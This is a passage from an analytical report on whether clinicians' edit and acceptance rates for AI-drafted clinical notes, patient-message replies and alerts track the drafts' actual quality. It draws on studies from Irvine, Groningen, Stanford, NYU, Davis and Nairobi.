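Akhlaghi and colleagues then used a language model to check whether the content of each addition was already in the transcript, even if the wording was different. It was there for 722 of the 872 additions (83%), including 147 of the 154 about the doctor's impression of what was wrong with the patient. So most of the time, the doctors were adding information that was in the transcript but missing from the scribe's draft.

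A language model can match passages that don't correspond, and Akhlaghi and colleagues report no check of its judgements. Four of the nine authors also have roles at the company that makes the scribe, but the finding is unflattering to the product, so their affiliation is less reason to doubt it. They don't emphasize the finding, and their paper is mainly about the time saved, which they estimated from average reading and typing speeds.

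The other 150 additions, about one in six, had no basis in the transcript. Jeong and colleagues estimate that over 45% of edited notes from a commercial scribe contain at least one ungrounded edit. The two figures may be consistent, because the 45% is a share of notes rather than edits, and 150 additions spread over 248 notes could easily affect a similar proportion.

### Sorting edits by cause

The edits in these studies have four main causes, which differ in what they imply about the draft.

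| Cause of the edit | Example | What it implies about the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | A clinician removes a transplant that the patient's spouse had | The draft was wrong or incomplete |
| Information the model lacked | A physician adds an exam finding that nobody mentioned aloud | The scribe needed another source of information |
| Billing or legal requirements | A surgeon spells out the weeks of physical therapy for an insurer | The draft may be accurate but doesn't meet an outside requirement |
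| Personal style | A clinician changes "right arm" to "R arm" | Very little |

Only edits that correct the model's errors count directly against a draft's accuracy. Omissions of the kind that Akhlaghi and colleagues found are among these errors if the missing fact belonged in the note. Hospitals should welcome corrections of errors more than any other edits, since each one keeps an error out of the record.

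How much missing information clinicians have to add to a draft depends partly on how they talk during the visit. Several of the Irvine clinicians had learned to describe things aloud so that the scribe would record them. If a patient points to a rash, for example, one of them will say that it is on the right arm. As more clinicians pick up this habit, they will have less to add afterwards, and the edit rate will fall without any change to the model. Connecting the scribe to the chart could have a similar effect, because the software could then look up a medication list that nobody reads out during the visit. Both changes help clinicians, but they don't mean that the model has become better at summarizing what it is given.

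Edits for billing and legal reasons show how well the draft fits the hospital's requirements. They may not add work, because the clinician would often have had to include the same details in a note written from scratch. Style edits don't indicate whether a note is accurate, but they do take time, and a clinician who has to make them in every note has a legitimate complaint about the product.

Assigning an edit to one of these causes can be difficult. Suppose the neurosurgeon adds to a draft that the patient had six weeks of physical therapy. If the patient mentioned the therapy during the visit, the scribe omitted it, but if it appears only in an old referral letter, the scribe could not have included it. In both cases the surgeon adds it because of the insurer's rule, so the edit also belongs under billing. An edit log contains neither the recording of the visit nor the surgeon's explanation,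 and a hospital would need both to identify the causes.

Software can do some of the work of sorting edits. Jeong and colleagues had a language model label edits by whether they changed clinical content, whether the model's input supported them, and whether they reflected a general standard or a personal preference. On whether the input supported an edit, its labels matched clinicians' judgements in 117 of 150 cases from one set of drafts. It did far worse on personal preference, matching the majority view of three nurse practitioners on only 13 of 25 edits. The nurse practitioners themselves were unanimous on just 16 of the 25. Clinicians evidently disagree about which edits are personal preference, so a hospital can't reliably exclude stylistic edits from its edit rate.

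### What a single total hides

An edit rate combines all four kinds of edit, weighted by their length. In an invented example, the average draft has 200 words and clinicians change 40 of them, an edit rate of 20%. Of those 40 words, 4 correct errors, 10 add information the model lacked, 12 satisfy billing rules and 14 change the style.

If the vendor introduces a shorter, bulleted format that clinicians like, and style edits drop from 14 words to four, the edit rate falls to 15%, even though the drafts contain as many errors as before. If the vendor instead halves the number of errors, and clinicians still catch the same share of them, the edit rate falls only to 19%. The second change is much better for patients, but a hospital could easily mistake the small drop in the edit rate for random fluctuation.

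Defenders of the measure can fairly reply that most edits are about clinical matters. In the Irvine content analysis, the codes for wording and style covered at most 19% of units, and the rest concerned matters such as symptoms, drugs and tests. In Melbourne, most of the additions were things said in the consultation that the scribe had omitted. Other things being equal, a scribe that gets fewer drug names wrong and leaves out fewer symptoms should need less editing. Clinicians' tastes and the billing rules are unlikely to change within a week, so if the edit rate jumps in the week after an update, the update is a plausible cause.

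I find this a more persuasive argument for looking at the edits than for relying on their total. A hospital that already stores the AI draft and the final version of each note could count changes to drug names, doses and the side of the body separately from other changes. These counts wouldn't show how many errors clinicians had missed, but if dose changes rose suddenly, the hospital could check those notes against the recordings.

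## What does it show when clinicians accept or override an AI draft or alert?

Acceptance rates measure how often clinicians choose to work from an AI draft, and edit rates usually cover only the drafts they chose. Most of the evidence on acceptance rates comes from drafted replies to patients' portal messages. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* found that 42% of US hospitals reported this use of AI in 2025.

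### Three events called acceptance

A clinician can start a reply from an AI draft, keep most of its text, or send it unchanged. Researchers have called each of these "acceptance" or "use", although clinicians start from drafts far more often than they send them unchanged.

In Groningen, clinicians often started from a draft but seemed to keep little of it. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues found that only 25% of all replies matched the draft by at least 10%. In those replies, though, the median word overlap with the draft was 86%.

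Many of the replies that fell below the 10% cutoff probably did use the AI draft. Replies that began from a draft but fell below the cutoff had a median overlap of 58% on ROUGE, compared with 16% for replies that clinicians began from a blank page. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues set the cutoff using BLEU, which normally penalizes a text for being shorter than the one it is compared with. If the draft was the reference, a reply made by cutting a 100-word draft to 30 words would score just under 10%, even if every remaining word came from the AI.

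Clinicians rarely send a draft unedited. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Afshar and colleagues in which 27 physicians used 17.5% of the drafts and sent only 2.6% with minimal or no edits.

A draft may be poor even if a clinician accepts it unchanged. In 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues tested whether primary care physicians would correct errors in drafted replies. The physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without edits, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

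### Acceptance rates in live use

The best-known rates come from hospitals that added GPT-4 or similar models to clinicians' regular inboxes in 2023 and 2024. Hu and colleagues include the Stanford pilot in their review. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* covers a larger study at NYU, and *Poetic or Prosaic?* evaluates drafts for 30 physicians at another academic health system.

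| Setting | Period | Users | Acceptance rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | July to August 2023 | 162 clinicians in primary care and gastroenterology | 20% | Replies with a draft available, averaged over clinicians |
| Pilot in 13 outpatient specialties | August 2023 to July 2024 | 323 clinicians and support staff | 38% | Drafts, as an average rate |
| Health system in *Poetic or Prosaic?* | September 2023 to August 2024 | 30 primary care physicians | 11% | Drafts shown |
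| NYU | October 2023 to August 2024 | Physicians and other staff, over 55,000 messages | 19% | Drafts shown |
| Groningen | March to June 2024 | 100 clinicians | 58% | Replies sent |

Stanford's 20% is an average over clinicians, not over replies. The average clinician used 8.6 of the 59.4 drafts available, so the pooled rate is only about 14%. A quarter of all replies had no draft, mostly because the pilot excluded messages that had attachments, were not in English or came from someone writing on the patient's behalf. As a share of all replies, the rate drops to about 11%.

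The gap was even larger at the health system in *Poetic or Prosaic?* Its software generated 66,200 drafts but showed physicians only 21,073. Physicians used 2,264, which is 11% of the drafts shown and 3% of those generated.

These rates describe older models. Models have improved a lot since 2024, so clinicians may accept today's drafts more often. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing where each reply came from. Drafts from Epic, a large vendor of health records, averaged 2.95 on a five-point scale. Drafts from a system the institution managed itself averaged 4.27 with GPT-4.1 and 4.39 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the raters thought these drafts would need less editing than Epic's.

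Good ratings don't guarantee that clinicians will use AI drafts. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024), 16 primary care physicians at NYU rated AI drafts about as highly as replies from health professionals. In live use at NYU, staff used about one draft in five as the starting point for a reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, published in May 2026, describes low use in live pilots and an almost universal need for edits, though its search for studies ended in September 2025.

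### What moves acceptance besides quality

Part of the difference between Groningen and the other hospitals may come from who took part. Clinicians in Groningen got access by completing an online course, so those with no interest in the tool could skip the course. Stanford enrolled everyone in two divisions and let them opt out. The screens also differed. At NYU, but not in Groningen, clinicians could ignore the buttons for a draft or a blank reply and use their usual reply window, which made it easier to pass over the draft out of habit.

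Use of drafts also varies by job role. In primary care at Stanford, clinical pharmacists used 44% of their available drafts, while physicians and advanced practitioners (such as nurse practitioners) used 15%. Physicians and advanced practitioners in gastroenterology used more (24%) but liked the tool less. Their net promoter score, the percentage of enthusiasts minus the percentage of detractors, was −19, compared with 13 in primary care. These groups are small, but they illustrate that people may use a tool more without liking it more.

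The pilot in 13 specialties found a similar mismatch between use and benefit. Clinicians used 43% of drafts and scheduling staff used 33%. But using a draft saved support staff an average of 23 seconds per message and clinicians only three seconds, a saving too small to distinguish from chance. A hospital that looked only at acceptance rates would conclude that the drafts helped clinicians more.

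A change in who uses the tool can be mistaken for a change in the drafts. In the test by Afshar and colleagues, a rewritten prompt reduced thumbs-down ratings but left use unchanged. Use then doubled to 35.8% in a follow-up that added 17 nurses to the 27 physicians. The nurses may account for much of the increase.

The mix of messages has a similar effect, because drafts fail in different ways on different kinds of message. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* assessed drafts for 139 general and 62 clerical messages in primary care. The drafts fell short in asking for information in 37% of the general messages and 13% of the clerical ones, and in delivering information in 40% of the general messages and 53% of the clerical ones. The model had access to the patient's medications but not the clinic notes, so it often lacked the facts it needed.

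Editing time varies with the type of message too. Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, summarizes work by Poursoltan and colleagues on how long physicians spend editing drafts. Messages that interpret clinical findings took the most time each, but scheduling messages took more time in total because physicians edited so many of them. An acceptance rate counts both kinds equally.

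Length and tone also affect whether staff use a draft. At NYU, staff were more likely to use drafts that were short, readable and informative. Physicians preferred concise, neutral text, and support staff were more open to a warmer tone. A vendor could therefore raise acceptance by shortening its drafts, which would help the reader but wouldn't make the medical content more accurate.

### The cost of reading a draft

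Clinicians have to read a draft to judge it, and this takes time even when they reject it. In Groningen, clinicians who kept at least a tenth of the draft spent 53 seconds between opening the message and starting the reply, while those who chose a blank page spent 34. Writing then took 74 seconds with the draft and 88 without. The total time was almost the same, 153 seconds with the draft and 157 without.

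The 34 seconds also suggest that some clinicians started from a blank page after only glancing at the draft or without reading it. A physician who already knows what to say may find it quicker to type two sentences than to check a drafted paragraph. Rejecting a draft for that reason is little evidence of whether it was correct.

NYU staff typically took 331 seconds to respond with a draft and 355 from scratch, a saving of about 7%. But NYU Tandon notes that time spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often offset this saving. In a retrospective study summarized by Overton (2026) in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, adopting the tool was associated with longer turnaround times, but using its drafts was associated with faster replies. After-hours work did not fall. Clinicians probably use drafts for the messages that are easiest to answer, and if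 so, some of those replies would have been fast anyway.

Clinicians can also become choosier with experience. In *Poetic or Prosaic?*, the use of drafts declined over the year, but successive improvements to the prompt increased the share of the text that physicians kept. The drafts may have improved while physicians lost interest. Or physicians may have learned to skip the mediocre drafts, which would lower acceptance and raise the share kept even if the drafts had not changed. Rising acceptance is just as ambiguous, because clinicians may only be getting used to the drafts.

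### How much of a colleague's draft would a clinician keep?

Heavy editing may not mean that a model is poor, since clinicians might edit a colleague's draft just as heavily. In the Dartmouth comparison of drafts with clinicians' own replies, Seegmiller and colleagues collected three expert replies to each of 40 partly synthetic messages and treated one clinician's reply as the draft for another's. The average edit-F1 was 0.24, so by their estimate a colleague's draft would save a clinician only about 24% of the editing. The best two models scored 0.25 and 0.26.

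On this measure, the best models were about as useful as another clinician. The experts disagreed a lot about what a reply should contain, especially about contingency plans, such as telling a patient to call if they feel dizzy, because some clinicians think these plans burden patients more than they help. So a clinician may heavily edit a draft that another clinician would have sent.

The models also had faults that are hard to explain as differences in taste. Without special instructions or training, they asked about symptoms in 2% of replies, compared with 36% for clinicians. They offered a medical assessment in 89% of replies, compared with 34% for clinicians. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman taking medication for acid reflux who wrote that her nausea would not go away. The AI draft suggested changing her diet,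 while her physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) claims more than the research showed. Seegmiller and colleagues did not time anyone, and they could not try their models on live messages because the hospital network was not yet using such tools in its clinics. The announcement also stresses that the team analyzed 146,000 conversations, but about 144,000 of these were training data, and the main tests used a few hundred messages.

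### Does the draft steer the reply?

Using acceptance or edit rates to measure draft quality assumes that the final text reflects the clinician's own view of what the patient should hear. If reading the draft changes that view, some of the agreement between the draft and the final text comes from the draft's influence.

Drafts seem to make replies longer. In Groningen, replies that clinicians started from a draft averaged about 54 words, compared with 34 for those started from a blank page, though clinicians may have chosen drafts for questions that needed longer answers. A trial at the University of California, San Diego, offers better evidence because it compared physicians who had the tool with colleagues who did not. Hu and colleagues report that access to drafts significantly lengthened replies and increased reading time but did not change the time spent replying.

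Examples from the San Diego trial suggest that physicians change the medical content of drafts more than the courtesies. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* describes one reply in which the physician kept the draft's opening paragraph and added details about the patient in the next. In another, the physician replaced a 103-word draft with a 59-word reply. If most replies are like these, the drafts' influence on tone and length is fairly harmless.

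However, the draft may also affect the advice. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues with six radiation oncologists and 100 invented patient messages. GPT-4's replies contained more education and less direct action than the physicians' replies, and about 7% posed a risk of severe harm or death. When physicians worked with the AI drafts, their replies became more consistent with one another. This is welcome if it removes careless variation, but dangerous if several physicians adopt the same mistaken suggestion. A count of retained words would not distinguish the two cases.

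A draft can probably influence a clinician's reply most through what it leaves out. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) points out that to catch omissions, busy clinicians have to think beyond answering the message and apply other checklists unprompted. The physician who asked about pregnancy had written the reply without the AI's suggestion about diet. A physician who started from that suggestion might have asked the same question, or might have spent the time improving the dietary advice. To find out, researchers would need to compare replies written with and without a draft to the same messages.

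### Overriding an alert

Hospitals have long experience with override rates from software that warns of drug interactions or allergies. Clinicians dismiss most of these warnings, often for good reasons. The patient may have taken both drugs safely for years, or the physician may already plan to monitor the blood level. Researchers have had reviewers look at each case to learn which dismissals were right.

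In an invented example, clinicians at each of two hospitals dismiss 90 of 100 warnings, an override rate of 90%. Reviewers judge that 85 of the dismissals were right at the first hospital but only 45 at the second. The first hospital mainly needs fewer warnings, while clinicians at the second should have changed 45 patients' prescriptions. Reviewers would also have to examine the ten warnings that clinicians followed at each hospital, because following a mistaken warning can do harm too.

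### AI Consult in Nairobi

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, combined a measure of how clinicians responded to an AI tool with ratings by outside physicians. The tool, AI Consult, is built on GPT-4o and was used in Penda Health's primary care clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians write the notes and make the decisions, and the tool checks their work for errors. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees were co-authors.

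AI Consult runs when a clinician leaves certain fields of the record, such as diagnosis or medications. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red warning covers the screen until the clinician acknowledges it. The clinician can then continue or change the decision, and the tool checks again after any change. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in at least one category was red.

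A high override rate may mean that clinicians did not see the warnings, did not read them, or disagreed with them. Timing was part of the problem. In early tests, warnings came after clinicians had already explained the plan to the patient, when it was awkward to take it back. In live use, heavy traffic slowed the tool's responses until Penda's engineers got the average below three seconds.

Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. For the others, the software ran the same checks without showing the results. This gave Penda a baseline that ordinary override rates lack. At the start, between 35% and 40% of visits ended in red in both groups, so clinicians who saw the warnings were doing little better than those who didn't. Without the comparison, Penda could have assumed that the tool had resolved the problems in the visits that did not end in red.

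Penda then improved the tool's reliability, coached clinicians and told them how their rates compared with their colleagues'. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with access and stayed at about 40% among the others. Clinicians with access also triggered fewer warnings. The share of their visits in which the first check was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. If clinicians learn to avoid the mistakes they recognize, the remaining warnings will be the ones they dispute, and a conventional override rate could rise. Penda's left-in-red rate avoids this problem because it is a share of all visits, not of warnings.

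Korom and colleagues tested whether the colours matched physicians' judgements of error. They had 108 physicians, who did not know about the tool, rate the records of 5,666 visits from both groups. The physicians found a significant treatment error in 68% of visits whose last treatment check was red, 54% of those with yellow and 34% of those with green. The pattern was similar for diagnoses, but error rates for the choice of tests did not clearly differ by colour.

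The colours were therefore informative but far from conclusive. Raters found no significant treatment error in about a third of the visits left in red, so some clinicians may have been right to ignore the warning. They also found a significant error in about a third of the green visits. The ratings themselves are imprecise, since pairs of physicians agreed only weakly on whether a visit contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29).

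From March to mid-April 2025, after the coaching began, clinicians with access to the tool made 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors than colleagues without it. In the preceding month, treatment errors were only 4% lower, which could be chance. Better responses to the warnings coincided with better-rated care, which supports a response measure more strongly than the message studies do. But both the tool and the raters relied on what clinicians had typed, so a clinician who added a missing line to clear a warning could improve both the response measure and the ratings without treating the patient differently. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had access said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

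## Do edit rates and acceptance rates match the measured quality of the drafts?

In Nairobi, Penda had both a record of how clinicians responded to its software and outside physicians' ratings of the same visits. Researchers who study AI drafts seldom have both. *For the record* notes that measures of editing burden are uncommon in research on ambient scribes, and teams that rate drafts carefully often don't log the edits. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Discharge Instructions for Diabetic Kidney Disease*, four experts rated instructions for 101 patients, but nobody systematically recorded how much the physicians had changed the AI's text.

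The few studies that measured draft quality alongside edit or acceptance rates disagree, largely because their reviewers worked under very different conditions. Edit rates match quality most closely when reviewers have a recording, enough time, and no reason to change anything except errors.

### Careful reviewers with a recording

*Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022) measured editing and errors on the same notes. Five general practitioners (GPs) listened to recordings of 57 mock consultations. For each consultation, they corrected five versions of the patient's history, four written by software and one by the doctor who held the consultation. Nobody told them that a doctor had written one of the versions. The editing screen timed each correction, and the GPs then listed every incorrect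 statement and omission in the uncorrected version.

Notes with more errors took longer to correct. The rank correlation between editing time and the number of errors was 0.83, where 1 would mean that both measures put the notes in the same order. The number of characters changed between the draft and the corrected note (the Levenshtein distance) was also a good guide to editing time, with a correlation of 0.78. Note length, which adds editing time whatever the quality of the draft, had a correlation of only 0.41.

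Editing time correlated more strongly with omissions (0.78) than with incorrect statements (0.60). Moramarco and colleagues suggest that typing in a missing fact takes longer than deleting or changing a wrong one. Edit rates probably have the same bias, because adding a missing fact usually takes several words and correcting a wrong dose takes only one.

Editing time was also not proportional to the number of errors. The software's notes had an average of 10.5 errors and took 136 seconds to correct, while the doctors' own notes had 5.2 errors and took 97 seconds. Correcting about half as many errors took only 29% less time, presumably because the GPs had to read the whole note either way.

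These results are the best evidence in favour of the proxy, but they probably overstate how well it works. The GPs compiled their lists of errors by copying passages from their own edits, so any error they overlooked was missing from both measures. They had just heard the consultation, and they had no insurer to satisfy. Even so, some of their edits weren't corrections. A senior clinician rechecked one of the doctor-written notes and found nothing wrong with it. The GPs had marked as incorrect some conditions that the doctor had inferred but the patient had not mentioned.

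The software was also much weaker than today's. The GPs complained most often about repetition, which a reader can spot without a recording. Current models write more fluently, so their errors may be harder to find.

Edit rates can also rise when quality falls sharply. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on real discharge summaries and then trained three successors, each only on the output of the previous model. This made the models steadily worse. Two physicians edited summaries from all four models for the same 25 patients until the text was clinically acceptable. They changed 56.8% of the first model's text, 65.4% of the second's, and an average of 87.6% for the last two.

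He and colleagues had no separate expert ratings of these summaries, so the evidence that quality fell comes from how they built the models and from their other tests. The edit rate also did not clearly distinguish the first model from the second. With only 25 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the first model's edit rate runs from 46.9% to 66.7%, which includes the second model's rate. A hospital could probably tell from its edit rate that a model had started to write nonsense, but most vendor updates will have much smaller effects.

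### Routine use at Davis and in Hawaii

In the Davis pilot, 31 volunteer physicians used a scribe in ordinary clinics for two months in the summer of 2024. Taylor and colleagues asked them to check some of their drafts for four kinds of problem: real information wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person, omissions, invented information, and bias. The physicians rated, from 0 to 5, the harm each error could do if nobody corrected it.

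They assessed 356 of the 7,545 drafts, usually on the day of the visit. They found that 18% had omissions and 11.5% contained invented information. In 19 drafts (5.3%), they found an error with potential for serious harm (a rating of 4 or 5). One of these drafts told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not proposed. Another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes.

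The vendor supplied edit figures for each of 960 notes. The median edit rate was 9.0%, and physicians left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Individual physicians' average edit rates ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, a range that differences in draft quality are unlikely to explain.

Edit rates match the measured quality of the drafts only in part. Most drafts were good and most needed little editing, but physicians edited 85% of the notes with vendor figures, while only 32% of the rated drafts lost points for an error. If both samples are typical of the pilot, physicians edited at least 53% of all notes even though the drafts contained no error that they would have rated above 0. Style, billing and added context could account for many of those edits.

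The unedited notes are just as hard to interpret. Physicians left 14.9% of notes unedited and found serious errors in 5.3%, so they could have signed anywhere from none to all of the seriously flawed drafts unchanged. Taylor and colleagues did not link each note's rating to its edits. The vendor's figures cover only about one note in eight, so even a linked analysis would have included perhaps 45 of the 356 rated drafts, and only two or three of those would have contained a serious error. Davis has since begun to study how well the vendor's metrics correlate with physicians' ratings.

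The results by specialty show that the measures can differ widely. The rating runs from 0 to 4, where 4 means no error with more than a negligible risk.

| Specialty | Drafts rated | Median rating | Notes with edit figures | Median share of words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family practice | 182 | 4.00 | 571 | 8.3% |
| Internal medicine | 115 | 4.00 | 364 | 9.5% |
| Ear, nose and throat | 26 | 4.00 | 21 | 34.4% |
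| Pediatrics | 18 | 3.80 | 4 | 22.4% |

All 26 of the ear, nose and throat drafts got the top rating, yet the specialty's median edit rate was about four times that of family practice. A hospital that used edit rates to choose which clinics to audit would start with the one whose drafts had the best ratings. The two measures agree better in pediatrics, which had the lowest median rating and the second-highest edit rate, but that edit rate comes from four notes. The ear, nose and throat figures are also uncertain. Only three physicians from the specialty took part, so one person's habits could account for much of the editing, and the 21 notes with edit figures may not all be among the 26 with ratings.

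The rating is also not very sensitive to a single serious error. Each draft starts with four points, one for each kind of problem, and loses a fifth of a point for each step of severity. One physician gave a draft the maximum severity of 5 for leaving out a CT scan discussed in the visit. With no other errors, that draft would still score 3 out of 4. For judging safety, the share of drafts with a serious error is more useful than the median score.

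*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* covers a pilot of Abridge's scribe at Hawaii Pacific Health from December 2024 to February 2025. Clinicians rated the accuracy of 494 draft notes and estimated how much of each needed editing. They gave 86.6% of the notes one of the top two ratings for accuracy, and said that 83.6% needed changes to less than a quarter of the text. The published results don't show whether the notes rated highly for accuracy were largely the same ones that needed little editing.

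Clinicians rated 200 notes extremely accurate but said that only 104 needed no editing, so they must have thought that at least 96 of the extremely accurate notes needed some. Some of those edits may have filled gaps, because the survey asked about thoroughness separately from accuracy. The same clinicians rated the notes and estimated how much editing they needed, so a clinician who liked the tool could have been generous on both questions.

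### Less editing, more false statements

A text can need less editing than another and still end up with more false statements. In the hospital course study at NYU, residents changed 31.5% of the AI summaries and 44.8% of the summaries written by the patients' own physicians. Small and colleagues then had eight senior hospital physicians compare the two edited versions for each patient, without telling them which one AI had drafted. Two of the physicians judged each pair, for a total of 200 comparisons.

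The senior physicians found the AI versions more complete. They judged the physician's original version freer of confabulations (false or invented statements) in 26% of comparisons and the AI version freer in 9.5%, and saw no difference in the rest. Most of the differences were slight. When Small and colleagues combined completeness and accuracy with conciseness and cohesion, the two versions were about equal overall.

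The edit rate therefore ranked the two kinds of summary in the same order as the completeness ratings but in the opposite order to the accuracy ratings. On average, the residents added 162 more characters to a physician's summary than to an AI summary, which accounts for nearly all of the difference in total character changes. This suggests that the physicians' summaries needed more editing mainly because more was missing from them. Corrections of false statements would have had much less effect on the edit rate.

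Small and colleagues take the lower edit rate as a sign that the AI summaries were better to begin with. But the edited AI versions were less accurate, so the rate may have been lower partly because residents didn't make corrections they should have made. The inference would be fair if the edited versions had been equally good in every respect that matters, since the AI text would then have reached the same standard with less work.

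The senior physicians saw only the edited versions, so the study can't show how many confabulations the AI drafts contained or how many the residents removed. The residents had ten minutes to read each patient's chart and three minutes to edit each summary. Small and colleagues concede that these limits may have been too strict and led to more errors. They also didn't assess whether the confabulations could have harmed anyone.

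The software was also an early version. It used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which could take in so little text at once that the tool had to work from summaries of summaries, and it often got the order of events wrong. Newer models don't need this workaround, so the result is a poor guide to how often today's summaries contain false statements. But it does show that a lower edit rate can occur with a less accurate final text. Small and colleagues say hospitals need further validation before treating any particular amount of editing as clinically significant.

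### Edits that don't improve the note

Frequent editing can also be a misleading sign of draft quality. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a Google system called g-AMIE on 60 invented cases, with actors as the patients. In a text chat, g-AMIE asked about symptoms and medical history without giving advice. It then drafted a visit note, with likely diagnoses and a plan, and a message to the patient. An experienced primary care physician reviewed and edited the drafts, then decided whether to send the message or arrange a follow-up.

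Two groups of clinicians, one of early-career physicians and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, did the same task as g-AMIE on the same cases. The reviewing physicians did not know whether a person or g-AMIE had written the drafts. A separate panel of physicians, who had the correct diagnosis and recommended next steps for each case, rated the drafts before and after editing.

Across the three groups, the reviewers saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections. Yet their edits to g-AMIE's drafts improved the quality of the diagnosis in only 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. Editing did not make g-AMIE's diagnoses or plans significantly more appropriate. Edits to the human clinicians' drafts, which also had more room for improvement, helped more often, improving the diagnosis in 12 cases for the early-career physicians and 10 for the nurse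 practitioners and physician assistants.

By these ratings, many edits did not correspond to faults in the draft. Some of the mismatch may reflect different preferences. Reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting its reasons for the diagnosis, and a panel member who wanted those reasons could have rated the shorter note lower. Reviewers also edited with patients, billing or later clinicians in mind, and the panel may have had a different reader in mind.

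The ratings could also be at fault. Vedadi and colleagues read the edits and report that reviewers consistently corrected confabulations and often added important tests or a recommendation for more urgent care. Such edits probably had some value. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that rating scales developed for notes written by people don't work well for notes written by AI. They point to earlier research in emergency departments, where agreement between raters fell sharply when human scribes wrote the notes.

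The experiment tested whether edits improved the drafts. It didn't test whether the most heavily edited drafts were the worst, so edit rates could still correlate with draft quality. The reviewers were also doing an unfamiliar task for fictional patients. Still, a hospital shouldn't assume that every clinically motivated edit marks an error in the draft, or that the signed version is better.

### Acceptance and rated quality

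In the g-AMIE experiment, reviewers approved the message to the patient, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases for g-AMIE, 93.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 80% for the early-career physicians. The panel rated the overall quality of the documents and the reviewer's decision favourably in 68.3% of cases for g-AMIE, 43.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 35.0% for the early-career physicians.

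The early-career physicians had both the lowest acceptance rate and the lowest quality ratings. But acceptance rates did not differ between g-AMIE and the group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, even though their quality ratings were 25 percentage points apart. When reviewers approve nearly everything, the acceptance rate can't rise much even if the drafts improve.

Stanford's pilot of AI discharge summaries had a lower acceptance rate and took place on a real ward. Stanford University (2026) says the results, published in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026, showed that the summaries were safe. The pilot ran for ten weeks with 11 physicians on one inpatient unit, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. Each night the software drafted a summary of the patient's stay from the admission and progress notes. The physicians received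 the drafts by email and could choose whether to use them.

They used AI text in 219 of 384 discharges (57.0%). They also gave feedback on 100 of the drafts as the software had written them, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. But they saw no potential for harm in 88 and thought only one was likely to cause moderate harm.

The acceptance rate does not match either direct measure. If physicians had used every draft they considered harmless, the rate would have been much higher than 57%. They also used drafts with known flaws. Of the 100 drafts with feedback, 88 came from discharges where the physician used AI text. At least 13 of these 88 had an omission and at least 8 had an inaccuracy, even if all 12 unused drafts had both. The physicians may well have corrected these flaws before signing, so using a flawed draft was not necessarily a mistake.

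Acceptance is a good proxy for quality only if the unused drafts were worse. Stanford can't tell from its pilot whether they were, because physicians gave feedback on 40% of the drafts they used and only 7% of those they didn't. Some physicians may also have ignored good drafts because the text was in their email and not in the health record. The software wrote 1,274 drafts, several for many of the patients, so the acceptance rate also depends on whether it is calculated per discharge or per draft. If physicians took text from one draft per discharge, they used about 17% of the drafts.

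Clinicians may also care more about the work a draft saves than about its accuracy. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) reports that physicians in one test rated AI notes higher than physicians' notes for readiness for real-world use. The paper suggests that physicians may tolerate minor inaccuracies if a note needs fewer edits.

### Limits of the direct measures

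Some of the disagreement between edit and acceptance rates and quality ratings comes from the ratings. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited 565 notes that three commercial scribes had written from the same 142 consultations and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes. The scribes had no access to a patient record, which would have supplied some of the names and dates they invented. Excluding those failures lowers the figure to 24.8%. Fox and colleagues warn that a failure rate depends on both the scribes and the instrument used to count the failures.

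Their 31.3% is close to the 32% of drafts in which Davis physicians reported an error, but this may be a coincidence. The Davis physicians rated drafts from their own visits and counted any missing detail they would have included as an omission. An outside auditor might not have counted the same details as omissions.

Disagreement between raters also limits how well any proxy can appear to perform. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between notes, as opposed to chance or the rater's habits. If those disturbances are independent for the two measures, then

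observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of edit rate)

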